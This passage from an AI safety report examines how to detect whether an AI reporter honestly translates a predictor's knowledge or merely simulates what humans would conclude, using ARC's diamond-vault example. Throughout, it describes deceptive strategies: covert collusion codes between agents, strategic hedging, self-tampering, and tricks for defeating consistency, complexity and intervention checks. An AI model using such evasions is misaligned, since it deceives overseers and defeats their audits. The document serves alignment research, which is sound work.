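*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports the same limit in a test of messages between AI agents. The test rewords a message and compares the effect on the intended recipient's behaviour with the effect on an uninvolved agent's. In a simulated market, the difference was 0.59 out of a possible 1 when the researcher had planted a code in the wording, and close to zero without one. A monitor that read only the sender's messages detected nothing in any of the 50 markets. But Denamganaï shows that if both agents respond only to what a message means, ideal rewording produces no difference, whatever the sender and recipient have arranged.

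Developers can leave out questions unrelated to the vault, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but not the question of whether someone tampered with the camera. The footage doesn't settle that question, so the reporter has many accounts to choose from wherever tampering is plausible.

ARC treats this second counterexample as a further pessimistic assumption because the encoding may take too much computation. The reporter has to find a complete and believable account for each message, and the auxiliary model has to work out the message from that account. Direct translation might take less computation. ARC could imagine cases in which the encoding is efficient, and under its worst-case standard those are enough to defeat the strategy, but it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only on this assumption. The difference matters to a developer choosing among imperfect methods,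 because a fix that makes dishonesty take a lot of computation may be enough in practice.

### When a person uses the answers

A person could take the auxiliary model's place. Someone who reads the answers in their ordinary sense shares no private convention with the reporter, but the human simulator's answers can then be more useful to that person than true answers.

Suppose a thief leaves with the diamond while the camera shows a recording of it on the pedestal. Asked where the diamond is, the direct translator answers that the thief has it. A person who hears only this might give a probability of 0.9 that the camera will show an empty pedestal. The camera shows the diamond, so the person's Brier penalty, the squared error of the forecast, is 0.81. Now suppose the person hears instead from the human simulator, which has already forecast the footage and gives the answer a person would give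 after watching it, that the diamond is on the pedestal. The person then gives a probability of 0.02 that the camera will show an empty pedestal, and the penalty is 0.0004. The direct translator could do as well if the person also asked about the recording, but the human simulator's answer leads to the right forecast without a second question, because it describes a world that works as the person expects.

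This simulator has to forecast the footage before it can answer, but that does not always take more computation than answering truthfully. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor can detect that tampering will succeed before it has computed what really happened. That is enough to forecast normal footage, and the simulator can answer from that forecast.

The bottleneck design has the same problem. The human simulator failed in the trapdoor case because it used only the opening footage. If it forecast the trapdoor first, it could answer as a person would after seeing the burglar fall. That answer would give the second model all the help it needed.

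### A model of the human as a subroutine

In another proposal, an AI that reasons with human concepts, perhaps better than any human, does part of the predictor's work. The predictor runs for a while, and the reporter translates the predictor's partial model of the situation into human terms. The other AI draws inferences from the translation, the reporter translates the results back, and the predictor completes its forecast.

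Direct translation could save computation here, because the predictor would not have to make those inferences itself. Human simulation would save none, because the human simulator must do the inference that the other AI was supposed to do before it can answer.

But a false description can also help the predictor by getting the other AI to do calculations for it. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter could describe a room where a computer is running that calculation, and add that what happens next depends on the result. The other AI would then work on the calculation, and the predictor could use the answer. If the other AI spent almost all its effort on calculations the predictor had chosen, this would be close to the best possible use of it, even though the described room had almost nothing to do with the real one.

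### Using the idea with output-only access

Guessing activations requires access to the predictor's internals. The subroutine proposal does too, because the reporter has to translate the predictor's intermediate state and put the results back. Forecasting observations doesn't require this access, but both forms of steganography remain possible, since they need only the answers and a model that has learned to interpret them. The human simulator's answers can also still be more useful than true ones. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues apply to the forecasting version as well, because it trains on behaviour alone.

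An auditor can avoid some of these problems by keeping the test out of training. Once the reporter is trained, the auditor gives its answers to an outside model and scores that model's forecasts. The two models have never trained together, so they have had no opportunity to develop a private code. They should also come from different model families, because Anwar and colleagues found signs that when a model had learned to disguise its reasoning, related models could partly decode it.

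But an outside model that takes words in their ordinary sense has the same weakness as a person. If the auditor scores the model's predictions of footage, the human simulator may do best. The auditor should instead score predictions of a discriminating observable that was not used to make the labels, such as a jeweller's later examination of the stone.

Suppose one in ten plans with normal-looking footage loses the diamond, and the jeweller always detects this. If the reporter answers "safe" every time, the outside model's best forecast for every plan with such footage is a 0.1 probability that the diamond is missing or fake, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the predictor has information that identifies the plans that lose the diamond, and the reporter gives it accurately, the penalty could fall to zero. The auditor can then have the predictor forecast the jeweller's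 verdict. If its penalty is 0.01 while the outside model's stays at 0.09, the predictor is using information that the outside model did not get from the reporter's answers.

The outside model may have failed to use what the answers contained. The auditor can check this by including plans in which someone removes the diamond in full view, and seeing whether the outside model correctly predicts the verdict from the reporter's answers. If it does, the difference on the other plans is more likely because the reporter left something out.

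## Checking reports against predictions, and the answer "I don't know"

A reporter's answer about one plan can look reasonable even when its answers about a thousand plans don't make sense together. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed running the same predictor on many inputs and penalising the reporter when a person finds the overall pattern of its answers implausible. In the simplest case, two plans and their footage are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions the tampering only where a person would notice it is probably a human simulator.

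### Tallying answers over many plans

The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, such as where the diamond is, and list every value it could take.
2. Sample many situations and plans, and run the predictor on each.
3. Each time, ask the reporter which of the listed values fits best.
4. Divide the count for each value by the total to get a probability distribution.
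5. Have a person score how implausible it is that a good predictor and a direct translator would produce this distribution.
6. Multiply the score by a constant (0.1 in the published pseudocode) and add it to the reporter's loss.

The pseudocode doesn't specify which quantities to test. Picking them at random would be inefficient, so Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for tests that the reporter is likely to fail. They are also more interested in conditional probabilities, such as how often tampering occurs among plans that share some feature. The penalty uses only the reporter's answers, so an auditor with output-only access could compute the same tally.

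The worked example is the earlier one about memory access, in which the predictor forecasts tampering in 49% of the plans and a successful defence in 1%, while people expect each in 1%. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 such plans. The diamond looks safe in about 500 of the forecasts, and the human simulator explains each of these as a person would, by tampering or by a successful defence. People think the two are equally likely and seldom need both to explain what they see. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 250 plans, a safe diamond in about 250, and both together in only a few, whereas about 62 plans would have both if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 490 plans, a safe diamond in 10, and both in about 5, which is the number expected if they are independent.

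The human simulator's answers are negatively correlated because it reasons backwards from the footage, and once one explanation accounts for a safe-looking diamond, the other becomes unnecessary. A real vault might lack the resources to do both, which would make the direct translator's answers negatively correlated too. But the human simulator's correlation will be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. If they overestimate it, the difference reverses, so the auditor has to compare people's expectations with the forecasts before deciding which correlation is suspicious. Somebody also has to notice that the memory access matters, which may take a lot of work.

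### Learning to look consistent

The penalty seems hard to cheat because a reporter has to answer each question without knowing which other inputs a person will compare it with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions several provers that can't communicate. The provers' answers must stay consistent under every combination of questions, so the verifier can check far more claims than it could with a single prover. The hope is that honesty would similarly become the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

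The breaker's reply is a human simulator that corrects its own artefacts. For each plan, it searches for a pair of facts that humans would wrongly correlate, such as tampering and a safe diamond. It then adjusts its answers to cancel the correlation while leaving the forecast footage unchanged. If it does this for enough pairs, it passes. It may score better than the direct translator, because it can introduce correlations opposite to the ones that are penalised.

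To do this, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on many other plans. But a medium-sized model might be enough. If the human's model has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could find many of the human's errors with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for direct translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may still give honesty a large computational advantage. But they suspect a cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People seem to need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before.

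An auditor who keeps the tally out of training may still catch a human simulator, because nothing has pushed it to cancel its artefacts.

### Agreement among reporters

Some entrants in the ELK proposal contest suggested training several reporters on different data, or from different random seeds, and keeping the ones that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if some reporters are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them too. Suppose eight of ten reporters are human simulators and two are direct translators. All ten agree about ordinary plans. When a plan hides a theft, eight answer "safe" and two answer "gone", so the developers discard the two that are right.

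For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training varied reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any one of them reports tampering. When reporters that performed equally well in training later disagree, the one that gives an alarming answer no person would have given is less likely to be imitating a person. This reasoning fails if developers have rewarded any of the reporters for giving alarming answers or for differing from the others.

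The rule also produces false alarms. If each of 20 reporters independently raises a false alarm on 1% of good plans, the owner will reject about 18% of them. That is probably acceptable, since the owner needs only one good plan. A more serious problem is that a search for plans that no reporter objects to will also find any plans that deceive all of them.

### Four numbers that should fit together

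An auditor can also compare what a model answers about a single plan with what it forecasts. The model may answer neither "safe" nor "gone" but "I cannot tell". This is *professed uncertainty*, whatever the model's forecasts imply. To test it, the auditor asks for four probabilities:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the diamond is gone? | 0.50 |
| If it is gone, how likely is the scale to read "empty"? | 0.95 |
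| If it is present, how likely is the scale to read "empty"? | 0.02 |
| How likely is the scale to read "empty"? | 0.85 |

The first three answers determine what the fourth should be:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485.

The model's forecast is 0.85, which leaves a gap of 0.365. This calculation uses the same relation as the inversion formula, but all four numbers now come from the model, so it no longer matters if the owner misunderstands the scale. The vagueness of "I cannot tell" also matters little. If it covers any probability of theft from 0.3 to 0.7, the forecast should lie between 0.299 and 0.671, and 0.85 is still at least 0.179 too high.

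The gap shows that the four answers can't all be the probabilities of a coherent model, but not which one is wrong. The first answer is the natural one to suspect, because only the forecast will eventually be checked against the scale.

The model can remove the gap by changing its third answer to 0.75, since the calculation then gives 0.475 + 0.375 = 0.85. The owner can test the new claim by leaving the diamond on the scale in full view. If the claim is true, the scale should read "empty" in about 15 of 20 trials. If the real figure is 0.02, it will hardly ever do so. But the model can limit its claim to the suspicious plan, where this test doesn't work because people need to know already whether the diamond is there, and no one can see it.

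Adding more instruments doesn't remove this escape. Let A be the probabilities that the model gives to every combination of readings if the diamond is gone, and B the probabilities if it is present. Suppose that the model's real probability of theft is π and that it admits only to a lower value p. It can then claim that, even if the diamond is present, there is a probability of (π − p)/(1 − p) that all the instruments will behave as though it were gone. Its answers fit together again, because

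p · A + (1 − p) · [ (π − p)/(1 − p) · A + (1 − π)/(1 − p) · B ] = π · A + (1 − π) · B.

In the example, π is about 0.89 and p is 0.5, so the claimed probability is about 0.78. The same claim can be made about one instrument or a hundred, but it becomes harder to believe as the instruments improve. A scale might well be faulty, but a scale, an x-ray machine and a jeweller are much less likely to all miss a diamond in front of them. Coherence alone can't rule out the claim, so a person has to judge whether it is plausible, as in the fifth step of the tally.

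### How coherent are model forecasts?

A gap is weak evidence of concealment if the model's probabilities are rarely consistent anyway. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models with ten kinds of check, including the four-number relation. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of logically related questions drawn from prediction markets and news articles. Forecasters that failed the checks less often tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while others gave little indication of it.

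In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence in 15 newer models. In each of 100 cases, they showed a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked it, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. Their measure is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model at its stated probabilities, divided by the total amount staked. Coherent probabilities allow no such profit.

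The vault's four numbers can be put on the same scale. The model's answers give 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for "gone and empty" and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for "present and empty". A bettor buys a $1 bet on each of these for 48.5 cents in total, and sells the model a $1 bet on "empty" for 85 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 36.5 cents, or about 0.122 per dollar staked. In the stock experiment, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The vault's gap would be about 60 times the average for the first model, but below average for the second. The comparison is rough because the subject and the number of events differ, but it shows why an auditor should first measure how incoherent the model is on similar questions where there is nothing to conceal.

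The 15 models differed about a hundredfold in coherence but much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models were usually the more accurate ones. Andrews and Sarkar also varied the way they asked GPT-OSS-120B, and several of their findings bear on the four-number test:

- Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence. An auditor should therefore ask the four questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make the numbers fit.
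- The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only a little.
- Irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Even a note that the person's phone battery was at 70% had an effect, so the four questions should have identical surroundings.
- Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more incoherence than simpler ones. The four-number test links the diamond to the scale, so an auditor should expect a somewhat larger gap even from an honest model.

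The method doesn't require knowing how events turned out, which makes it attractive for latent facts. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that stated probabilities may not match beliefs, and that coherent probabilities can be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

### Why a model might answer "I cannot tell"

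A gap well above the model's usual level still has several possible explanations. The first is strategic hedging, in which the model withholds a plain answer because giving it would work against some aim. The second is a trained habit of caution. If raters marked down confident mistakes more than vague answers, training could produce this habit even in a model with nothing to hide. The third is incoherent reasoning like that in the stock forecasts.

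The last possibility is that the model forecasts using knowledge it doesn't draw on when it answers questions about the diamond. It may have learned from thousands of readings that plans of this kind end with an "empty" scale, without connecting this to theft. In the extreme case, the forecast comes from a shortcut, such as the correlation with power cuts, and "I cannot tell" is a fair description of what the model knows about the diamond.

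Three further checks would help to tell these explanations apart. The auditor can repeat the test on a plan whose forecasts imply that the diamond is present. The auditor can also ask about something unimportant, such as whether a spare lamp is still on a shelf that has a sensor under it. Finally, the auditor can show the model its own forecast of 0.85 and ask what it implies about the diamond. The table gives the results expected under each explanation, not experimental findings.

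| Explanation | Forecasts imply the diamond is present | The lamp | The model sees its own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic hedging | Plain answer of "safe" | Little or no gap | It explains the forecast away, for example by blaming the scale |
| Habit of caution | Still "I cannot tell" | Similar gap | It keeps to 0.5 |
| Incoherent reasoning | Errors in either direction | Errors in either direction | Any of the numbers may change |
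| Unconnected knowledge | Still "I cannot tell" | Gap if the model has not connected sensor and lamp | It raises P(gone) towards 0.89 |

The last question is probably the most useful, because it separates a model that had not drawn the inference from one that resists it. The auditor should get the two conditional probabilities beforehand, in a session that doesn't mention a theft. If the model first puts the chance of a false "empty" at 0.02 and raises it to 0.75 only after seeing the argument's conclusion, the auditor should ask for the reason and check it. The model may have a good one, as with the vibration that revealed a faulty scale.

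A capable model that recognised these tests could hedge about lamps as well as diamonds, and its behaviour would then look like habitual caution. Hedging this widely would also make it much less useful on harmless questions, which might deter it. If it doesn't, the auditor has to use dependent tasks, where a model that acts on the theft while professing uncertainty shows that it knows about the theft.

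### Coherence as a training target

Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models in training for coherent probabilities. This seems sensible for improving forecasts, but it is riskier for finding hidden knowledge. Suppose developers add the four-number gap to the loss. Scale readings hold the forecast at 0.85, so the model can close the gap either by raising P(gone) to 0.89 or by raising the chance of a false "empty" to 0.75. If the footage deceived labellers into marking the diamond as safe, only the first change makes the model disagree with their labels. Training would then favour the second change, which is a false excuse, and the test would no longer expose it.

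Auditors can withhold some checks from developers, because a check that developers have not optimised against may still reveal problems. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a language model a set of related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. Its consistency improved on the checks it was optimised for but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. However, this forecaster adjusted a model's outputs, and training a model for coherence might generalise differently.

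There is better evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge in *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), a 2025 method that labels a dataset without human help. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. ICM searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

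P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label when predicting it from all the others. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two solutions that reach different answers to the same problem, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could score highly by giving every example the same label.

The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search proceeds. The model then trains on the finished labels. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

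ICM did as well as training on correct labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and identifying common misconceptions. In another task, models decided which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%, even though the annotators' labels were perfectly consistent. Wen and colleagues also used no human labels to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses. It achieved 75.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels.

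These results show that a model can have knowledge that its human labellers lack, and that coherence can help bring it out. But ICM finds a concept that already makes sense to the model, which may not be the one its developers want. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. In the vault example, "the diamond is gone" and "a person would conclude that the diamond is gone" are both coherent concepts, and U(D) does not favour the first.

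Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept competes with the truth. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompt. They also tested several kinds of probe. They trained some without labels and others on easy labelled statements that compare numbers, in the hope that these would generalise to harder questions.

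In the first test, a model had to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones. The prompt also mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement stands out more to the model. Most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

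The exceptions were ensembles, which combined the scores of many probes. One version gave a probe a positive weight if it agreed with the rest on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. This is some evidence that agreement among probes can help, but the ensembles did not avoid the wrong concept in a similar test on online comments.

A second difficulty is that the cases that matter may be rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, only the probe trained on easy number comparisons scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. A vault's records would be similarly unbalanced, since most plans don't lose the diamond.

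Without correct answers to compare against, developers may not notice such failures until a method fails catastrophically. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Such interference could make the failures even harder to notice.

Their third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no factual answer, and looked for methods that were confident about the first and unsure about the second. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods did this, although some were good at the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that the method that feeds labels back into the prompt ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A developer who used such a method to get past a reporter's "I cannot tell" could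 get a confident answer even when the predictor has no information about the plan in question.

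## Proposals that need the model's internals

If two reporters give the same answers to every training question, training on answers can't separate them. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties, called regularisers, based on a reporter's parameters and on the computation it does. Training then minimises the sum of the question-answering loss and the penalty, so if the labels contain no mistakes, it favours the reporter with the smaller penalty. A penalty that favoured the direct translator would also protect it against a few labelling mistakes, because training would favour the human simulator only if the mistakes outweighed the difference in penalties.

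The second impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out using a regulariser, because the theorem assumes indifference between capable agents, which a regulariser removes. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which read a model's internals, could provide the feedback. The difficulty is finding a regulariser that always favours the honest reporter.

An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can't apply such a penalty but can look for similar signs, such as how long the model takes to answer. The substitutes below, and the judgements about them, are this report's own inferences, not ARC's, unless the text names another source.

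### Penalising complexity and computation

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to find each human concept among the predictor's nodes. This suggests penalising the reporter's complexity, for example by adding up the squares of its parameters. Developers could also train a reporter for a single question. The direct translator would then need only a few concepts, but the human simulator would still need most of its model of people.

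However, the translation can grow while the human model stays the same size. ARC imagines a predictor that represents physical fields and a reporter that has to count the people in a room. The reporter has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into solid bodies, and solid bodies into people. Each extra layer makes the translation longer, until it is more complex than the human model. The same thing can happen in the Game of Life. As the patterns that people see as objects get larger, the direct translator grows faster than the rules for how the objects behave, because it has to store every cell of each pattern.

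An auditor who can't count the reporter's parameters could train small outside models to predict its answers from the plan and the forecast footage, and find the simplest model that succeeds. This works worse than the original penalty. Inside the system, the direct translator can use the predictor's inferences and needs parameters only for the translation. An outside model would have to make those inferences again, so honest answers would look complicated even where the translation is easy. Preferring simple answers would therefore favour the human simulator whatever the size of the predictor.

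The human simulator also seems slower, because it has to run inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look the answer up. But penalizing computation time has the same weakness when the predictor is very large, since the direct translator may have to read many of the nodes in a predictor that has 10¹³ of them. The human simulator's computation time can rise too, because it reasons as well as it can and some inferences take extremely long. The direct translator may be able to reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and the time this saves could grow with the predictor's size.

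ARC found this approach more promising than its earlier attempts. Developers would need training questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning and quick to answer by translation, and ARC couldn't rule out that such questions exist. The approach could help even if the fastest reporter weren't entirely honest. If the reporter used direct translation for part of its work, developers could try to separate that part from the rest.

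Response time is a poor substitute. Most language models do roughly the same amount of computation for each word they write, so the delay often depends more on the hardware and the length of the answer than on how the model reached it. The delay also includes the predictor's work. Suppose the whole system takes ten seconds, with a random variation of 100 milliseconds, and the two reporters differ by 5 milliseconds. An auditor would have to repeat a question 10,000 times to measure the average delay to within about 1 millisecond. Even then, the counterexample would apply, because with a large predictor the slower reporter may be the honest one.

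### The robber who tampers first

ARC also considered penalising a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The forecast footage comes last, since the predictor has nothing left to compute once it has a forecast. The human simulator needs that footage, while the direct translator can use the nodes for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The reporter chooses which activations to read, and the penalty counts all the computation that went into them. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

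Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in the vault minute by minute, and each minute takes one unit of computation. A robber puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 30. At minute 50 the screen rips, and people watching the video realise what has happened. The direct translator can answer "gone" after 30 units. The human simulator needs 50, because it can't determine what people will conclude until the simulation reaches the rip. The story is ARC's and the minutes are only for illustration, but the example shows why penalising computation looks promising.

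ARC's counterexample is a more careful robber, who will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. He tampers with the camera before he touches the diamond. By minute 10, he has made sure that the camera will show a safe diamond whatever happens and that nobody will ever find a clue. It is then already certain that people won't believe he has taken the diamond, even though it is not yet certain whether he will.

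When each further minute that a reporter computes is penalised, it benefits from looking for any argument that lets it stop early. An honest reporter stops once it can show that the diamond will be safe or gone. A reporter can stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is safe. Suppose that in one training case the robber tampers at minute 10, hears a guard at minute 30 and runs away without the diamond. The labeller correctly marks the diamond as safe. The honest reporter has to compute at least 30 minutes, while the reporter with the shortcut answers after 10. Both are right, so the penalty favours the shortcut. In another case no guard comes and the robber takes the diamond, but the reporter with the shortcut still answers "safe" at minute 10.

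The vault's own AI could also do the tampering, instead of a robber. Christiano and colleagues note that the AI might tamper in this order because no other kind of tampering would make such a reporter answer "safe". A search for plans that pass the reporter's check would then find the ones whose tampering the reporter can't detect.

Answers alone aren't enough to apply this penalty, because they don't show when in the computation the answer was determined. Asking the model for a chronology of the burglary wouldn't help either, because the order of events in the world matches the order of computation only if the predictor simulates the world forwards. It may instead infer earlier events from later evidence. Abram Demski, a contest prize-winner, observes in *ELK Thought Dump* that such reasoning destroys any simple match between the causes in a computation and the causes in the world it describes.

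An auditor with internal access could stop the predictor's computation before it reaches the theft and check whether the reporter already answers "safe". The nearest output-only test is to give the system the plan up to minute 10 and ask how likely a theft is by the end of the hour. An honest reporter should give an uncertain answer, while one using the shortcut would answer "safe". But a person who saw the same opening would also expect the diamond to stay safe, so an auditor who doesn't know about the tampering would see nothing wrong with that answer. The test therefore works only for tampering that the auditor already knows about. Cutting the plan short also gives the predictor a different problem instead of stopping it partway through the original one.

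### Limiting what the reporter can use

Several contest entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. If the reporter chooses the activations as it goes, the limit again fails in the case of the careful robber, because establishing what people will believe may take fewer activations than establishing what is true. Developers could instead give the reporter a fixed set of activations for each question. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language, with no fixed place for the claim about the diamond.

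A third version gives each of many reporters a random subset of the model's activations, in the hope that some subsets are enough for translation but not for human simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every subset large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

A questioner without access to activations can hide parts of the input, which ARC considered as a training method. If a clue to the theft might be in the hidden part, the human simulator has to predict whether the labeller saw it. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that predicts this as well as it can, using the fact that the labeller was confident enough to answer. This simulator may still be much simpler than the direct translator, so hiding input fails as a training method for much the same reason as the original proposal. In an audit, a wrong prediction would be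 informative only if the auditor knew the right answer.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant known as "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version must contain the answers to a large set of questions without letting another model reconstruct the footage. This is meant to keep the reporter from working out what a person would conclude from the footage.

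In the counterexample, the compressor does the human simulation itself. If the set contains 20 yes-or-no questions, the compressor works out how a person would answer each one and stores the answers in 20 bits. Those bits contain everything the reporter needs to match the labels, and nothing about the footage beyond what the answers imply. ARC notes that this encoding can be smaller than any that would support direct translation, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning for people. Finding the best encoding may take too much computation, since the naive method lists every possible world. ARC expects a real compressor to use direct translation in some places and something closer to human simulation in others.

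An auditor could ask the system for a very short written summary and have a second model answer questions from it. The counterexample applies fully, because a summary of what a person would conclude can be just as short. The answers also only have to be plausible, whereas Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's question-and-answer bottleneck tested its answers by forecasting the footage.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

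The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187. It would give gibberish if attached to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many predictors. Their algorithm searches for the simplest alternative predictor that still makes the reporter's answers look plausible. The penalty is large if this alternative is much simpler than the real predictor. They reason that a good dictionary reveals a lot about the language it translates, so the direct translator's parameters should also help to specify the predictor.

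A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its predictor. Before each answer, it checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor against that description. If the detail is wrong, it gives nonsense; otherwise, it answers by simulating a person. The reporter therefore works with only one predictor, and the check adds little computation. Memorising the description takes parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms under the same few laws might be. A good predictor also needs a starting state, which may include people and therefore be complicated, so ARC doesn't consider the question completely settled.

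Two entrants proposed penalising any reporter that could easily be adapted to many predictors. This would catch the memorising reporter if its check were easy to remove. But the reporter's computation could be so scrambled that removing the check would be as hard as training a human simulator from scratch.

An auditor without internal access can't attach a reporter to a different predictor. The auditor could compare several complete systems that forecast the same footage, but their agreement would show very little, because human simulators working from the same footage would agree, and so would direct translators if their predictors had all worked out what happened. A reporter wouldn't need the memorising trick to pass this comparison, because it is never separated from its own predictor.

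### Small changes to the plan

A reporter rewarded for being sensitive to the predictor's state can earn that reward by using the state as a random number to vary its answers. An auditor gets a better test by looking for pairs of plans for which the predictor forecasts the same footage but makes very different forecasts of the scale's reading. A human simulator that uses only footage will give the same answer for both plans. If the answers differ, the auditor can check whether the reporter answers "gone" for the plan where the scale is more likely to read "empty".

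A reporter that varies its answers at random would do this in about half of the pairs where its answers differ, and in at least 30 out of 40 such pairs only about once in 900 audits. The random-number counterexample therefore fails against this test, provided that the variation is unrelated to the scale. But a human simulator that uses the scale's forecast would pass, and the auditor can't run the test when every available forecast is the same for both plans.

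Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should produce small changes in its answers. In ARC's illustration, a robber repeatedly puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

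To turn this into a penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed. They could use the distance between the predictor's activations in the two cases. But if the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting a single "not" reverses the meaning while barely changing the activations, so the direct translator's answers would be highly discontinuous. Using a more continuous representation may not help, because the world itself can be discontinuous. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to a completely different position a few seconds later.

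An auditor can instead measure the change in the plan, for instance by the number of milliseconds the screen takes to go up. The counterexample about sentences then doesn't apply, because the predictor's internal language no longer matters. The counterexample about the ball still applies, because a tiny change in timing might really decide whether the robber succeeds. The scale can help. If its forecast stays at 0.85 while the answer switches from "gone" to "safe" at exactly the speed where the screen becomes invisible, the robbery is unlikely to have suddenly failed. This is one of the more useful output-only tests, but only for an auditor who knows which part of the plan to vary.

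### Supposing that the diamond is gone

Demski won his prize for using the reporter to intervene on the predictor:

1. A person questions the reporter about a plan.
2. The person chooses a different answer to one question, such as "The diamond is gone".
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
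5. The reporter, which doesn't receive the chosen answer, answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The person now knows something that the footage may not show. If the footage still shows a diamond, a reporter that simulates someone who has seen only the footage will answer "safe" when asked again, and the person will know this is wrong. An operator who plants a trick has a similar advantage, but can only use tricks people can invent. Here the change is inside the predictor, so nobody has to know how a thief could have done it.

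Demski himself found a counterexample in "ELK Thought Dump". The reporter can reserve one section of the predictor's state for notes. To change the state to one in which the diamond is gone, it writes "assume the diamond is gone" in that section and changes nothing else. It later reads the note and answers as a person making that assumption would. ARC describes the same trick and adds that a note is a much smaller change than a realistic theft, so a search for the smallest change will select the note. ARC also thinks that the facts behind an answer may have no fixed place in the predictor, which would make a clean intervention difficult.

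Demski points out that a reporter looks suspicious if it always reads the same place. An auditor with internal access could look for this, but the reporter could spread its note over many places. Adding random noise to the state might erase the note, but it might also damage the information that the direct translator needs.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader asked what would go wrong if people changed the predictor's input instead of its state. The reply was that this should work too, apart from the problems already known. An input affects the forecast only through the predictor's state, so changing inputs can produce only some of the states that a direct intervention can. Getting the desired answer may also take a larger change.

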